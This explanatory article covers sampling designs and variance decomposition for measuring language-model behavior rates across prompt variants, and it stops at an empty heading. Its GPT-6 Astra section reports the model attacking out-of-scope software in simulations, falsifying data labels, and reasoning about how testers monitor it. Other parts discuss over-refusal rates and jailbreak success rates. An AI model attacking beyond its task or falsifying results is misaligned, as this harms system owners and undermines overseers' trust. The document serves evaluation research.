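# Estimating AI behavior rates from many prompts: sampling designs and variance decomposition

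## What a behavior rate is and why one prompt is not enough

A behavior rate is the share of a language model's responses, across a specified set of prompts, that show a specified behavior. The behavior can be anything an observer can mark as present or absent, such as refusing a request, complying with a harmful one, giving a false answer, or acting outside the limits of an assigned task. Developers publish these rates in system cards, the documents on testing and safety that accompany new models. Government institutes and academic groups publish them too, and readers use them to compare models or judge whether one is fit for release.

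Computing the rate takes one division, but it is hard to know how far the result generalizes. A model can respond differently to two wordings of the same question, and even to the same wording on two occasions, so the rate measured with one wording may be far from the rate across all the ways people ask it.

### From a request to a percentage

Suppose a tester wants to know how often a model refuses harmless questions about computers. One of her requests is for a way to shut down a frozen program, where "request" means what she wants the model to do, apart from the wording and format she uses to ask. She writes this request as "How do I close a program that has frozen on my laptop?" and as "How do I kill a program that has frozen on my laptop?" The model nearly always answers the first question but often refuses the second, even though "kill" is the ordinary technical word for the same operation.

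She puts each question into a template, which is fixed wording and format with a slot for different requests. One template is "Answer in at most three steps. Question:" followed by the question. The complete text she sends is a prompt. Prompts that make the same request are variants of each other, whether they differ by a paraphrase ("kill" for "close") or only in format ("Q:" for "Question:").

The model then generates its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random according to them. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If token $i$ has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is proportional to $\exp(z_i/T)$, so a low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring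 tokens. At a temperature of 1, the same prompt can produce an answer on one run and a refusal on the next, because drawing "Sorry" early in the response changes the probabilities of all later tokens. Each response is one sample. In tests of agents, which are models that work through many steps with software tools, a sample is an entire run.

The last component is the judge, the program or language model that labels each sample as showing the behavior or not. A program that searches for phrases like "I can't help" is a crude judge of refusals. Subtler behaviors require a language model. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes using an older OpenAI model to read the written reasoning of Astra, which was released in September 2026, and flag passages about how testers will grade or monitor Astra. Judges make mistakes, which need a separate correction.

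If each refusal is labeled 1 and every other response 0, the average label is the estimated refusal rate. Suppose the tester samples 100 responses to each prompt and counts 1 refusal for "close" and 70 for "kill". The estimated per-prompt rates are 1% and 70%, and their average is 35.5%, which is far from both. If she had written only one of the prompts, she would have reported 1% or 70%, and either figure would have been a fair estimate for that prompt.

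Setting the temperature to zero removes nearly all the randomness between runs, but the difference between wordings remains. By convention, the software then always picks the top-scoring token, so repeated samples from the same prompt are identical or nearly so, and each prompt's rate moves to about 0% or 100%. This may make the difference between wordings look even larger.

### The arithmetic for independent samples

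Suppose each sample is a refusal with probability $p$. The mean of the 1-or-0 label is then $p$. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, follows from the two possible outcomes. A refusal lies at distance $1-p$ from the mean and occurs with probability $p$, while a non-refusal lies at distance $p$ and occurs with probability $1-p$:

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

The variance is 0.09 for $p = 0.1$. It reaches its maximum of 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and falls to 0 as $p$ approaches 0 or 1, where every label is the same.

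Variances of independent quantities add, so the average of $n$ independent labels has variance $p(1-p)/n$. The square root of this variance is the standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate.

Now the invented numbers that the later calculations will reuse: 1,000 samples, of which 100 are refusals. The estimate is 10%, and the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{1000}} \approx 0.0095,$$

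or 0.95 percentage points. The average of many independent labels follows a bell-shaped normal curve quite closely, and 95% of a normal curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its center. The 95% interval is therefore 10% plus or minus 1.86 points, which is 8.1% to 11.9%.

The "95%" means that if testers repeated the whole study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. Statisticians call that share the coverage. Under this formula, halving the interval's width takes four times as many samples. For example, 400 refusals in 4,000 samples would give an interval of 9.1% to 10.9%.

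### What fails when samples share a prompt

All of this assumes that the labels are independent, meaning that one label gives no information about another. The assumption is reasonable if the tester draws 1,000 different prompts at random from the population she cares about and takes one sample from each. It fails if she writes ten prompts and takes 100 samples from each, because some samples from a prompt help predict the others. If 40 of the first 80 samples from a prompt are refusals, about half of the remaining 20 probably will be too.

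Suppose the ten prompts in the invented study yield 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9, 25 and 50 refusals. The total is still 100 in 1,000, and the simple formula still gives an interval of 8.1% to 11.9%. But if the tester hadn't thought of the prompt with 50 refusals, she would have counted 50 in 900, or 5.6%. If she had happened to write a second prompt just like it, she would have counted 150 in 1,100, or 13.6%. Both estimates fall outside the interval. Leaving out that one prompt shifts the estimate by 4.4 points, whereas leaving out a random tenth of the data would typically shift it by about 0.3 points if the samples were independent.

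The variance of a sum equals the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance of every pair. The simple formula assumes that samples are independent, so it sets every covariance to zero. But if 1,000 samples are split evenly across ten prompts, 49,500 of the 499,500 pairs share a prompt. These pairs have a positive covariance on average, because samples from a high-rate prompt tend to be refusals together. How much this adds to the variance depends on how widely the per-prompt rates differ, as the formula for grouped samples shows.

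In the extreme case, nine prompts always get an answer and the tenth always gets a refusal. The tester again counts 100 refusals in 1,000 samples, but she has only ten independent observations, one per prompt. Her standard error for the wider population of prompts is $\sqrt{0.09/10}$, or about 9.5 points, ten times what she would have computed by treating the 1,000 labels as independent. Drawing another thousand samples from each prompt would not reduce it.

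If the tester cares only about those ten prompts, the simple interval from 8.1% to 11.9% is wide enough, and in fact slightly too wide, because samples from a fixed prompt are independent draws. The interval is too narrow if she presents the 10% as the model's rate on harmless computer questions in general, which is how most people would read it.

### Early evidence from formatting

In an early study, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the format of prompts and kept the meaning the same. The prompts were few-shot, meaning they included a few solved examples before the question. They measured accuracy, the share of correct answers, which is the behavior rate for answering correctly. On LLaMA-2-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, format alone changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

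That 76-point gap is the largest they found, and it comes from 2023 models, so it is not a good estimate of the typical gap or of the gap in a current model. Still, the sensitivity persisted in their tests with larger models, with more solved examples and after instruction tuning (further training on following instructions).

Sclar and colleagues also found that how well a format works for one model correlates only weakly with how well it works for another. The ranking of models can therefore depend on the format, and using the same format for all of them does not make the comparison fair. Testers could trust a ranking from a single format if changing the format shifted every model's score by the same amount.

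### A current case: unrequested attacks in simulation

Behavior rates now inform safety advice. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, announced on 28 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activity in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and none for GPT-5.5. The institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's blocking classifiers switched off, and the model could not reach any live system. It concluded that sandboxing and monitoring may be necessary in addition to OpenAI's standard safeguards.

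Help Net Security doesn't report the number of runs or scenarios behind these percentages, and a reader needs both to interpret them. As a hypothetical example, 7 attacks in 24 runs and 292 in 1,000 both round to 29.2%. The simple formula gives an interval of 11% to 47% for the small study and 26% to 32% for the large one. Even the narrow interval would be misleading if the 1,000 runs came from a handful of scenarios.

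OpenAI did publish counts for tests that the institute ran earlier, in the system card of 3 September. The test put Astra in a simulated cybersecurity exercise where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models made up the result of every tool call, so two runs from the same starting prompt could diverge because of randomness in the simulator as well as in Astra. When the written scope of the exercise did not mention internet access, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 samples (12.0%). When the institute edited the scope to rule out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500 (0.4%).

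Adding a prohibition changes the request, so these two prompts are not variants in the sense above, and one would hope to see the rate fall. Still, the simple interval around 60 in 499 runs from 9.2% to 14.9%, which gives no indication that the rate could fall to 0.4% with the prohibition. Another 5,000 samples under the original wording would only have narrowed the interval around that wording's own rate. The 12.0% and 29.2% figures must also differ in either the runs they used or how they defined an attack.

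Other tests of the same two models gave the opposite ranking. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, gave them a simulated research task and counted the runs in which they falsified data labels. OpenAI ran both models on tasks from its staff's coding traffic and counted flags for serious misaligned actions.

| Behavior and setting | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Reported by |
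|---|---|---|---|
| Completed attack outside the task's scope, simulated cybersecurity exercise | 29.2% of runs | 6.3% of runs | Help Net Security |
| False data labels, simulated research task | 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%) | 36 of 100 runs (36%) | OpenAI |
| Flags for serious misaligned actions, internal coding tasks | 34 in 54,218 tasks (0.063%) | 73 in 54,218 tasks (0.135%) | OpenAI |

The results do not contradict each other, because the behaviors differ from row to row. But we can't conclude from them whether Astra generally misbehaves more than its predecessor. OpenAI concluded from its own evaluations that Astra is better at staying within its authorized scope, but Astra was worse on the institute's scenarios.

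The rows also differ in how they spread their samples. Apollo took 10,000 baseline runs of Astra on one simulated task. The simple formula turns 17 in 10,000 into an interval of 0.09% to 0.25%. That is probably precise for that task under that prompt, but when Apollo's prompts explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs. The coding comparison covers 54,218 tasks, so no single task can dominate the total. Tests of agents can have both few tasks and few runs per task. In another exercise, AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks for 122 runs in total, or fewer than nine runs per model on each network if the split was even.

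Even with a large and varied set of prompts, the measured rate depends on how the prompts were chosen. OpenAI built one of its main safety benchmarks around conversations that its existing models were handling badly, and it cautions that the benchmark's error rates do not represent average production traffic. Such a set can show whether a new model improves on those failures, but not how often ordinary users will encounter them.

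## Which rate is being estimated

In the invented study, a tester took 100 samples from each of ten prompts and counted 100 refusals in all, so her estimate of the refusal rate is 10%. Statisticians call the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate the estimand. The same 10% can estimate several estimands, and the width of the interval around it depends on which one she means.

### One prompt, a list, a population

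Let the per-prompt rate $p_i$ be the probability that one sample from prompt $i$ shows the behavior, at stated settings and under a stated definition of the behavior. Sometimes this rate is all a tester needs, as when a company sends the same prompt to a model every night.

If she cares about a fixed list of $m$ prompts, the estimand is their average rate,

$$\theta_{\text{list}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i.$$

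If the prompts stand in for a larger population, let $P$ be a prompt drawn at random from that population, with distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and let $p(P)$ be its rate. The estimand is then the expected rate of such a draw,

$$\theta_{\text{pop}} = \mathbb{E}_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}[\,p(P)\,].$$

The distribution $\mathcal{D}$ specifies which prompts can occur and how often. It could cover the harmless computer questions that users sent last month, or the paraphrases that a certain program would produce from ten given questions. A model could easily refuse 2% of the first population and 10% of the second.

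The tester's best estimate of both averages is the same 10%. Only the uncertainty differs.

### NIST's two accuracies

The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., February 2026) distinguishes the two averages. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in a fixed benchmark, while generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those. Keller and colleagues tested 22 AI models on three benchmarks. Some of their analyses used mixed models, which narrow the interval for generalized accuracy but require more assumptions.

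NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares the intervals for benchmark and generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The two accuracy estimates are about the same for each model, but the intervals for generalized accuracy are wider. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A common formula divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST, this formula gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

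The same two definitions apply to refusals or misbehavior. But "similar to those in the benchmark" needs more care, because testers often choose prompts they expect to cause trouble. For OpenAI's benchmark of conversations that its models were handling badly, the generalized rate is the rate on further conversations of the same kind.

### Why the interval for a fixed list is narrower

Write $\hat\theta$ for the tester's estimate. Its distance from the population rate has two parts:

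$$\hat\theta - \theta_{\text{pop}} = (\hat\theta - \theta_{\text{list}}) + (\theta_{\text{list}} - \theta_{\text{pop}}).$$

The left bracket comes from chance in which responses the model generated, and the right bracket from chance in which prompts were on the list. The right bracket drops out if the claim is only about the prompts on the list.

With $n$ samples from each of $m$ independently drawn prompts, the variances are

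$$\text{list: } \frac{W}{mn}, \qquad \text{population: } \frac{B}{m} + \frac{W}{mn},$$

where $W$ is the sample-level variance (the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$) and $B$ is the prompt-level variance, the variance of the true rates across prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the same two-part formula for benchmark questions. More samples per prompt shrink only the $W$ term, so for a population claim the error cannot fall below $\sqrt{B/m}$ however many times she reruns the same prompts.

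In the invented study, $W$ is about 0.067, so the standard error for the ten-prompt list is $\sqrt{0.067/1000}$, or 0.82 points. For the population, she can use the variance of the ten observed rates, 0.0252, which already includes both between-prompt and within-prompt variation. The standard error is then $\sqrt{0.0252/10}$, or 5.0 points, about six times as large from the same 1,000 labels.

The simple formula for independent samples gave a standard error of 0.95 points, which is wrong for both the list and the population. The formula divides a total variance of 0.09 by 1,000. Of that variance, 0.067 comes from sampling and 0.023 from differences among the ten prompts. The 0.023 should be left out when estimating the rate for the list, and divided by ten rather than 1,000 when estimating the rate for the population.

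*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a study of repeated runs on coding problems, found that pooling the runs misstates the uncertainty by a factor of about two in either direction. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, explains that the pooled interval is about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed problems and about half as wide as it should be for new ones. Ye also describes an extreme case in which a model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Every repeat on those problems gives exactly 50%, so the correct interval for that list has zero width, but the pooled formula still gives an interval wider than zero.

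She may also test only part of a known list, a case between testing the whole list and sampling from an unlimited population. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) describes the survey-sampling approach, which treats the population as fixed and finite and the selection of its members as the only source of randomness. If she draws $m$ prompts at random from a list of $M$, she multiplies the $B/m$ term by $1 - m/M$, the finite-population correction. In the invented study, $B$ is about 0.0246 after sampling noise is removed from the variance of the observed rates, and the standard error depends on $M$ as follows.

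| Length of the list from which the ten prompts came | Standard error of the 10% estimate (invented data) |
|---|---|
| 10 (all tested) | 0.8 points |
| 20 | 3.6 points |
| 100 | 4.8 points |
| Unlimited | 5.0 points |

Even a list of 100 prompts can be treated as nearly unlimited if she has tested only ten of them. With larger samples, the finite-population correction matters a good deal. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, predicted how much a benchmark score's standard deviation grows when testers draw the same number of problems from fewer sources. Predictions that left out the finite-population terms were off by 13–21% on a math benchmark and 25–35% on a software benchmark.

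The right estimand depends on the claim. Ye recommends the fixed list for reporting a score on a published benchmark, comparing two models on the same problems, and auditing a fixed collection, since a repeat of any of these would use the same problems. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) also estimates true accuracy on a fixed bank of questions, even though each model answers only some of them. The fixed list also suits a developer who checks whether an update raised refusals on its standard 500 prompts. If the developer then announces that the model refuses fewer harmless questions in general, that claim is about the population, and the developer should report the wider interval.

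### Equal weights are a choice too

Both averages so far depend on an implicit choice of prompt weights. In $\theta_{\text{list}}$, every prompt has weight $1/m$, but users send some prompts more often than others. A more general estimand is $\sum_i w_i p_i$, where the weights $w_i$ add up to 1.

Suppose the prompt with a 50% refusal rate in the invented study accounts for 1% of what users send, and the other nine prompts share the rest equally. The weighted rate is then 6.0%. If that prompt instead accounts for 30% of what users send, the same data from the same model give a weighted rate of 18.9%.

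Weighting prompts equally can also weight requests very unequally. Suppose the eight prompts with the lowest rates are variants of one request, with an average rate of 3.1%, and the other two are variants of another, with an average rate of 37.5%. Averaging over prompts gives 10%, whereas averaging over requests gives 20.3%. If the number of variants per request only reflects how many paraphrases someone happened to write, it is hard to defend using that number to set the weights.

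Qiu measured a shift of this kind on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories. The target was the average over all 500 tasks, so repositories with more tasks counted for more. Picking repositories with equal probability and taking the plain mean of the drawn tasks gave scores 3 to 4 points too low. A larger sample drawn the same way would not remove the shift. Equal weights are an acceptable default and make results easy to compare, but a report should state them as part of the estimand.

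### Fixed and random factors

Besides prompts, a tester can vary things like templates, temperatures and judges. Statisticians call each of these a factor and its values levels, so three templates are three levels of the template factor. A factor is fixed if her claim is only about the levels she used, and random if those levels represent others she could have drawn. A random factor adds variance to the estimate because another study would draw different levels. Treating the factor as fixed avoids this variance but limits the claim to the levels she tested.

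A template is a fixed factor for a company that wraps every user question in the same text before sending it to the model. For a tester who uses five templates to represent the many ways people lay out a question, the template is a random factor, and the five are a small sample of those ways.

Temperature is usually fixed, because a developer sets it to a particular value. Miller advises against lowering it just to reduce noise, since the rate at the new temperature is a different quantity. In his example, a model takes a true/false test with one-token answers, and its chances of answering correctly are spread evenly between one third and 1 across the questions. Its expected score is 67%. At temperature zero, the model always answers correctly when its chance was above one half and always answers incorrectly otherwise, so the expected score rises to 75%. The variance between questions also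 grows about fivefold. A tester who wants to know what users experience at temperature 1 would get the wrong number from a test at temperature zero, and she would see no sampling noise that might alert her to the error.

Judges can be treated as fixed or random. If a company acts on whatever a particular classifier flags, the estimand is that classifier's flag rate, and the judge is fixed. Human raters who label responses as rude or polite are better treated as draws from the people who might have done the rating. Neither treatment corrects an error that all the judges share.

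Published analyses mix fixed and random factors. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), whose data include safety benchmarks, treats prompts as random, and the modality and search conditions as settings to compare. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) treats six named Gemini models as a fixed factor and uses random effects for 428 test items and the nine subtests that contain them. Treating items as random draws seems natural, since someone could write more of the same kind, but it is less clear what a tenth subtest from the same population would be. Both papers justify their random effects as a way to handle correlated observations, which is a weaker purpose than generalizing to new prompts or subtests.

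In practice, the number of levels limits the choice between treating them as fixed and treating them as random. Suppose a tester uses two templates and finds refusal rates of 4% and 16%, with so many samples that sampling noise is negligible. If she treats the templates as fixed, she has two precise rates and a precise average of 10%. If she treats them as random draws, the average has a standard error of 6 points. The usual 95% multiplier for two observations is 12.7, so the interval would be 10% plus or minus 76 points, and she would know almost nothing about templates in general. It is better to report the two rates separately than to report only an average, which would hide this uncertainty.

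### The objection that nobody drew the prompts

Miller describes the population behind his formulas as "hypothetical, infinite, unseen". A skeptic can object that testers don't sample prompts at random from any such population. They write prompts themselves, copy them from older collections, or keep the ones on which an earlier model failed. The 95% in a 95% interval refers to repetitions of the study, and it is unclear what a repetition is if nobody can say how new prompts would be produced.

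*LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), which gives advice on testing models that screen research papers, reflects some of this. It asks researchers who report intervals to state very clearly which population the intervals apply to, and it lets them omit intervals for a benchmark on a single dataset if they report the full counts of correct and incorrect decisions. This exemption is a little too lenient for a model whose answers vary between runs, because another run on the same list would give somewhat different counts.

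One way to answer the skeptic is to draw the prompts by an actual random process. A tester can sample prompts at random from a month of user logs, fill the slots of a template with random entries from a list, or have a language model write paraphrases under a fixed instruction at a fixed temperature. In each case she can state the process, and anyone with access can run it again. $\mathcal{D}$ is then the distribution of prompts the process produces, and the population is no more hypothetical than a coin's future tosses.

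The claim can then cover only prompts generated by that process, and it must account for the process's stages. GSM-Symbolic is a set of math problems made by turning existing questions into templates and filling each template many times. When Qiu drew 100 problems from it, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points if the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points if they came from ten. So a tester who writes ten questions and has a program produce a thousand random rewordings can generalize to further rewordings of those ten questions, but she cannot treat the thousand prompts as a thousand draws from the questions people ask.

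Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* argues that generalizing from 430 correct answers out of 500 to differently worded items, other formats and real deployment is a larger inference than generalizing to other items drawn the same way. The larger inference is not a statistical one, so a larger item pool or a tighter interval does not justify it.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about safety tests in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They ask testers to specify what counts as the behavior, the distribution of requests and the conditions of the test before computing a rate. A difference in rates between two sets of harmful requests describes real use if the sets follow what users actually send in two risk areas, but if developers put the sets together by rough rules of thumb, the difference may only show that one set was harder. The researchers also checked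 ten prompts that an earlier study had used as prohibited political requests. For one of them, answering would clearly have broken the relevant policy; seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed.

The objection therefore applies to a hand-picked set presented as a sample of what users ask, but not to a process that the tester states and actually runs. The ten prompts in the invented study fall somewhere in between if she simply made them up. The 5.0-point standard error is still worth reporting as a measure of how much the result depends on which prompts she happened to write, but it doesn't support a 95% guarantee about users. If she wants a claim that assumes nothing about a population, she can treat the ten prompts as a fixed list and estimate the rate for that list alone.

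### At least once in k samples

All the rates so far concern a single sample. Testers also report the share of prompts that show a behavior at least once in $k$ samples. For a prompt with rate $p_i$, the probability that all $k$ independent samples lack the behavior is $(1-p_i)^k$, so the probability of seeing it at least once is

$$1 - (1 - p_i)^k.$$

If a prompt produces the behavior in 10% of samples, the chance of seeing it at least once in 20 samples is 88%, because $0.9^{20}$ is about 0.12. Both the per-sample rate and the at-least-once rate correctly describe the prompt.

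With several prompts, the at-least-once rate depends on both the average rate and how the rates vary across prompts. Each row below has an average rate of 10%, and the middle row treats the observed rates in the invented study as the true rates.

| Rates of the ten prompts (invented) | Average per-sample rate | Expected share with at least one refusal in 20 samples |
|---|---|---|
| All at 10% | 10% | 88% |
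| As observed, from 0% to 50% | 10% | 51% |
| One at 100%, nine at 0% | 10% | 10% |

The per-sample rate measures how often users will encounter a behavior. If a behavior is harmful even when it happens only once, the at-least-once rate is more suitable, provided $k$ matches the number of attempts that will occur. Apollo's 0.17% per-run rate of falsified labels for GPT-6 Astra implies an 82% chance of at least one falsification in 1,000 independent runs of the same task.

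Confusing the two can reverse or invent a finding. Chouldechova and colleagues liken it to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. A larger sample would not fix that comparison, because the estimands differ. They distinguish conceptual coherence, the requirement that the estimands be worth comparing, from measurement validity, which is whether the reported rates measure those estimands accurately.

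Their main example is an earlier study that reported success rates of 89% for one method of getting models to comply with harmful requests and 31% for another. For the 89% figure, the study in effect counted a prompt as a success if any of 392 responses succeeded, while for the 31% figure it used one response per prompt. If each response had a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in 392 responses would be 98%, so the gap could have arisen even if single responses succeeded equally often with both methods. The methods may still differ in effectiveness, but these figures are not enough to tell whether they do.

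Chouldechova and colleagues then took 49 samples per prompt at each of 49 sampling settings, using 100 prompts and two open Llama 2 models. The per-sample rate stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the at-least-once rate rose with temperature. This happened because, as the temperature rose, the rates of many prompts fell, but more prompts moved from practically zero to slightly above it. These changes roughly canceled in the average, but the small increases were enough to produce at least one success in 49 tries. Reporting only the at-least-once rate would have suggested that the model had become much more compliant.

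The same ambiguity arises with templates. Suppose one template makes a model refuse request A every time and request B never, and a second template does the opposite. The highest refusal rate for any single template is 50%, but the share of requests that the model refuses under at least one template is 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some papers use the label "Top-1" for the first quantity and others use it for the second. Both quantities generally rise as a tester adds templates.

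At-least-once rates also become impossible to estimate when $k$ is much larger than the number of samples taken. Ye shows that the data then support only a lower bound, because a prompt that has never shown the behavior may still have a small positive rate. Two of the ten prompts in the invented study gave no refusals in 100 samples. A prompt with a true refusal rate of 1% would give no refusals in 100 samples 37% of the time, but it would almost certainly give at least one in 1,000. If the estimated rates for the other eight prompts are about right, the share of prompts with at least one refusal in 1,000 samples could be 80% or close to 100%, and the tester can't determine which from her data.

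## How prompt variants are made and checked for equivalence

Two testers who start from the same question but use different paraphrasing instructions or filters sample from different populations of prompts, so they may well estimate different rates. Any step in making the variants can also change what a prompt asks for without anyone noticing, and then the per-prompt rates differ for reasons other than wording.

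### From seed requests to a frozen set

Testers make variants from original prompts called seeds. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) studied harmless questions that models wrongly refuse. They pooled prompts from three public benchmarks, removed repeats and drew 2,000 seeds at random, from which they built a set called ParaGuard.

Writing variants by hand gives the most control. In *AlienBench*, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) asked models to describe a creature from another planet and scored each description from 0 to 10 by how many of its features depart from those of Earth animals. To test the effect of wording, they reworded the prompt in five ways, with verbs like "picture" and "envision" in place of "imagine". They avoided "extraterrestrial" because they saw it as openly asking for a departure from Earth, and "animal" because it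 would narrow the category.

Rule-based edits are less flexible but easier to check. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) altered grade-school math problems by replacing the characters' names or by reformatting numbers ("$5" as "5 dollars"). It discarded any pair in which the edit made the problem ambiguous, leaving 341 pairs with new names and 336 with new number formats.

A grid of formats combines several independent choices. Four ways to label the answer options, three separators and two positions for the instruction give 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 formats of each question without rewording it. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) lists DOVE, a 2025 dataset, as covering changes to the prompt and its instructions but not paraphrases. PromptSuite, a 2025 software framework, covers both paraphrasing and formatting, according to *QSTN* (2025), a paper on a tool for giving questionnaires to language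 models.

Language models can produce paraphrases in bulk. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite each instruction once under each of five strategies. One strategy reorganizes the syntax and swaps in synonyms, and another changes the tone, for example to legal or casual. For ParaGuard, Anonto and colleagues generated five variants of every seed by changing the vocabulary, shifting the level of formality, softening or hardening keywords, or rewriting more freely. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) applies 20 linguistic changes to each of 440 unsafe instructions on 44 topics, which adds 8,800 prompts.

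The tester then filters out variants whose meaning has changed, removes near-duplicates and has people read at least some of the rest. Finally, she freezes the set by storing the exact text of every variant before sending any to the model under test. If she could drop variants after seeing their refusal rates, she would be tempted to drop those with unusual rates, which affect the variance most.

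### A variant that changes the request

Here are five invented variants of the question about a frozen program.

| | Variant (invented) | Method | Same request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How do I close a program that has frozen on my laptop? | Seed | Yes |
| 2 | How do I kill a program that has frozen on my laptop? | One-word swap | Yes |
| 3 | Question: How do I close a program that has frozen on my laptop? | Format rule | Yes |
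| 4 | A program on my laptop has stopped responding. How can I shut it down? | Model paraphrase | Yes |
| 5 | How do I shut down a program that has locked my laptop? | Model paraphrase | No |

The fifth variant comes from replacing "frozen" with "locked up", and then "locked up" with "locked", which changes the meaning of the request. A program that locks a laptop could be ransomware, but it could also be a parental control or an employer's security software, and a model might have good reason not to explain how to disable either of those. A high refusal rate on this prompt would not be evidence that the model is sensitive to wording.

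One such slip can account for most of the measured variation between prompts. Suppose the ten prompts in the invented study were all meant to be variants of one request, but the prompt with 50 refusals in 100 samples turns out to make a different request. Dropping it lowers the estimate to 5.6% and reduces the standard error for the population of variants from 5.0 to 2.6 points. The variance of the observed per-prompt rates falls from 0.0252 to 0.0062, so about three quarters of the apparent sensitivity to wording came from the one bad paraphrase.

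### What has to stay the same

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, requires variants to keep the same task or grading rubric, content inserted into the template, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. If one variant asks for a single letter and another for a worked solution, the second might get more correct answers simply because the model reasons before answering.

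This rule allows writing "Q:" for "Question:" but excludes some other changes that testers call format changes. For example, asking for a structured data file instead of a sentence changes both what the model must produce and how the scoring program reads it. Messing suggests treating such changes as separate factors in the design.

Romanou and colleagues use a simpler criterion for benchmark questions. They count a variant as equivalent if it leaves the correct answer unchanged and removes no information needed to find it. This works well when there is an answer key, but a refusal study has no correct answer to compare. In most cases, a tester can instead ask whether one good response would fully serve both prompts and whether the developer's policy would treat both the same way. Instructions for force-quitting a program serve the first four variants in the table, but someone whose laptop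 has been locked by ransomware needs different help.

Even careful writing by hand leaves some borderline cases of equivalence. One of the AlienBench rewordings asks for an "organism" on "a planet other than Earth", where the original asks for a "creature" on "an alien planet". All ten models scored higher with the rewording, by an average of 2.4 points on the 10-point scale. Each model wrote only ten descriptions per rewording, so the individual scores are noisy, but increases in all ten models are unlikely to be chance. An organism can be a plant or a microbe, so the models may have responded sensibly to a slightly different request.

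Sclar and colleagues found that format effects correlate only weakly between models, so if a variant shifts every model's results in the same direction, that is a good reason to reread it to check that its meaning hasn't changed.

### Why similar embeddings are not enough

Reading thousands of variants is slow, so many pipelines use an automatic filter. An encoder, a small language model trained for the purpose, converts each text into a list of numbers called an embedding. For a seed with embedding $u$ and a variant with embedding $v$, the filter computes the cosine similarity,

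$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated texts. It keeps the variant if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

ParaGuard's first filter uses a threshold of 0.60. A second caps character overlap at 0.90 to exclude cosmetic edits. A third combines three automatic safety classifiers into one score and keeps prompts scoring between 0.30 and 0.70. About 10,000 prompts remained, including the seeds.

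These gates measure similarity of topic and vocabulary much better than similarity of intent. "How do I read the messages on my phone?" and "How do I read the messages on my wife's phone?" share nearly all their words and would probably clear a threshold of 0.60 easily, but the second may describe spying. A stricter threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because it would reject faithful paraphrases that use slang or other unusual words before it rejected a one-word change like this one. A small shift in apparent intent rarely affects accuracy on a math problem, but it can by itself determine whether a model refuses a request.

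ParaGuard is especially exposed to this problem. Hardening a keyword can make a harmless request look harmful, and the middle band of safety scores selects prompts that the classifiers score as ambiguous. The share of refused prompts ranged from 1.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 62.2% for Llama 2 13B. The higher rate surely includes many needless refusals, but the gates can't show how many refused variants still made the seed's harmless request. The inconsistency measure also depends on embeddings, since it compares each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the model accepted.

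High average similarity can also hide errors in individual variants. In *Mind the Language Gap*, Buscemi, Lothritz and colleagues (2025) tested models for social bias with templates in several languages. They compared four models as paraphrasers and requested 2, 5 or 10 paraphrases of each template in a single prompt to encourage variety. Average cosine similarity to the original stayed between 0.85 and 0.95 however many they requested. In preliminary tests, though, some paraphrases switched from plural to singular. When the program inserted the group names, one such paraphrase became "Is a men better than a women?" Stating in the instructions whether the original was singular or plural made the paraphrases much more reliable.

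Buscemi and colleagues paraphrased the templates before filling in the groups. This is good practice because every group then appears in the same sentence, so a difference between groups can't come from the paraphrasing. But their main test used only one paraphrase per template, so they could not measure how much the results varied among paraphrases.

### What people find when they read the variants

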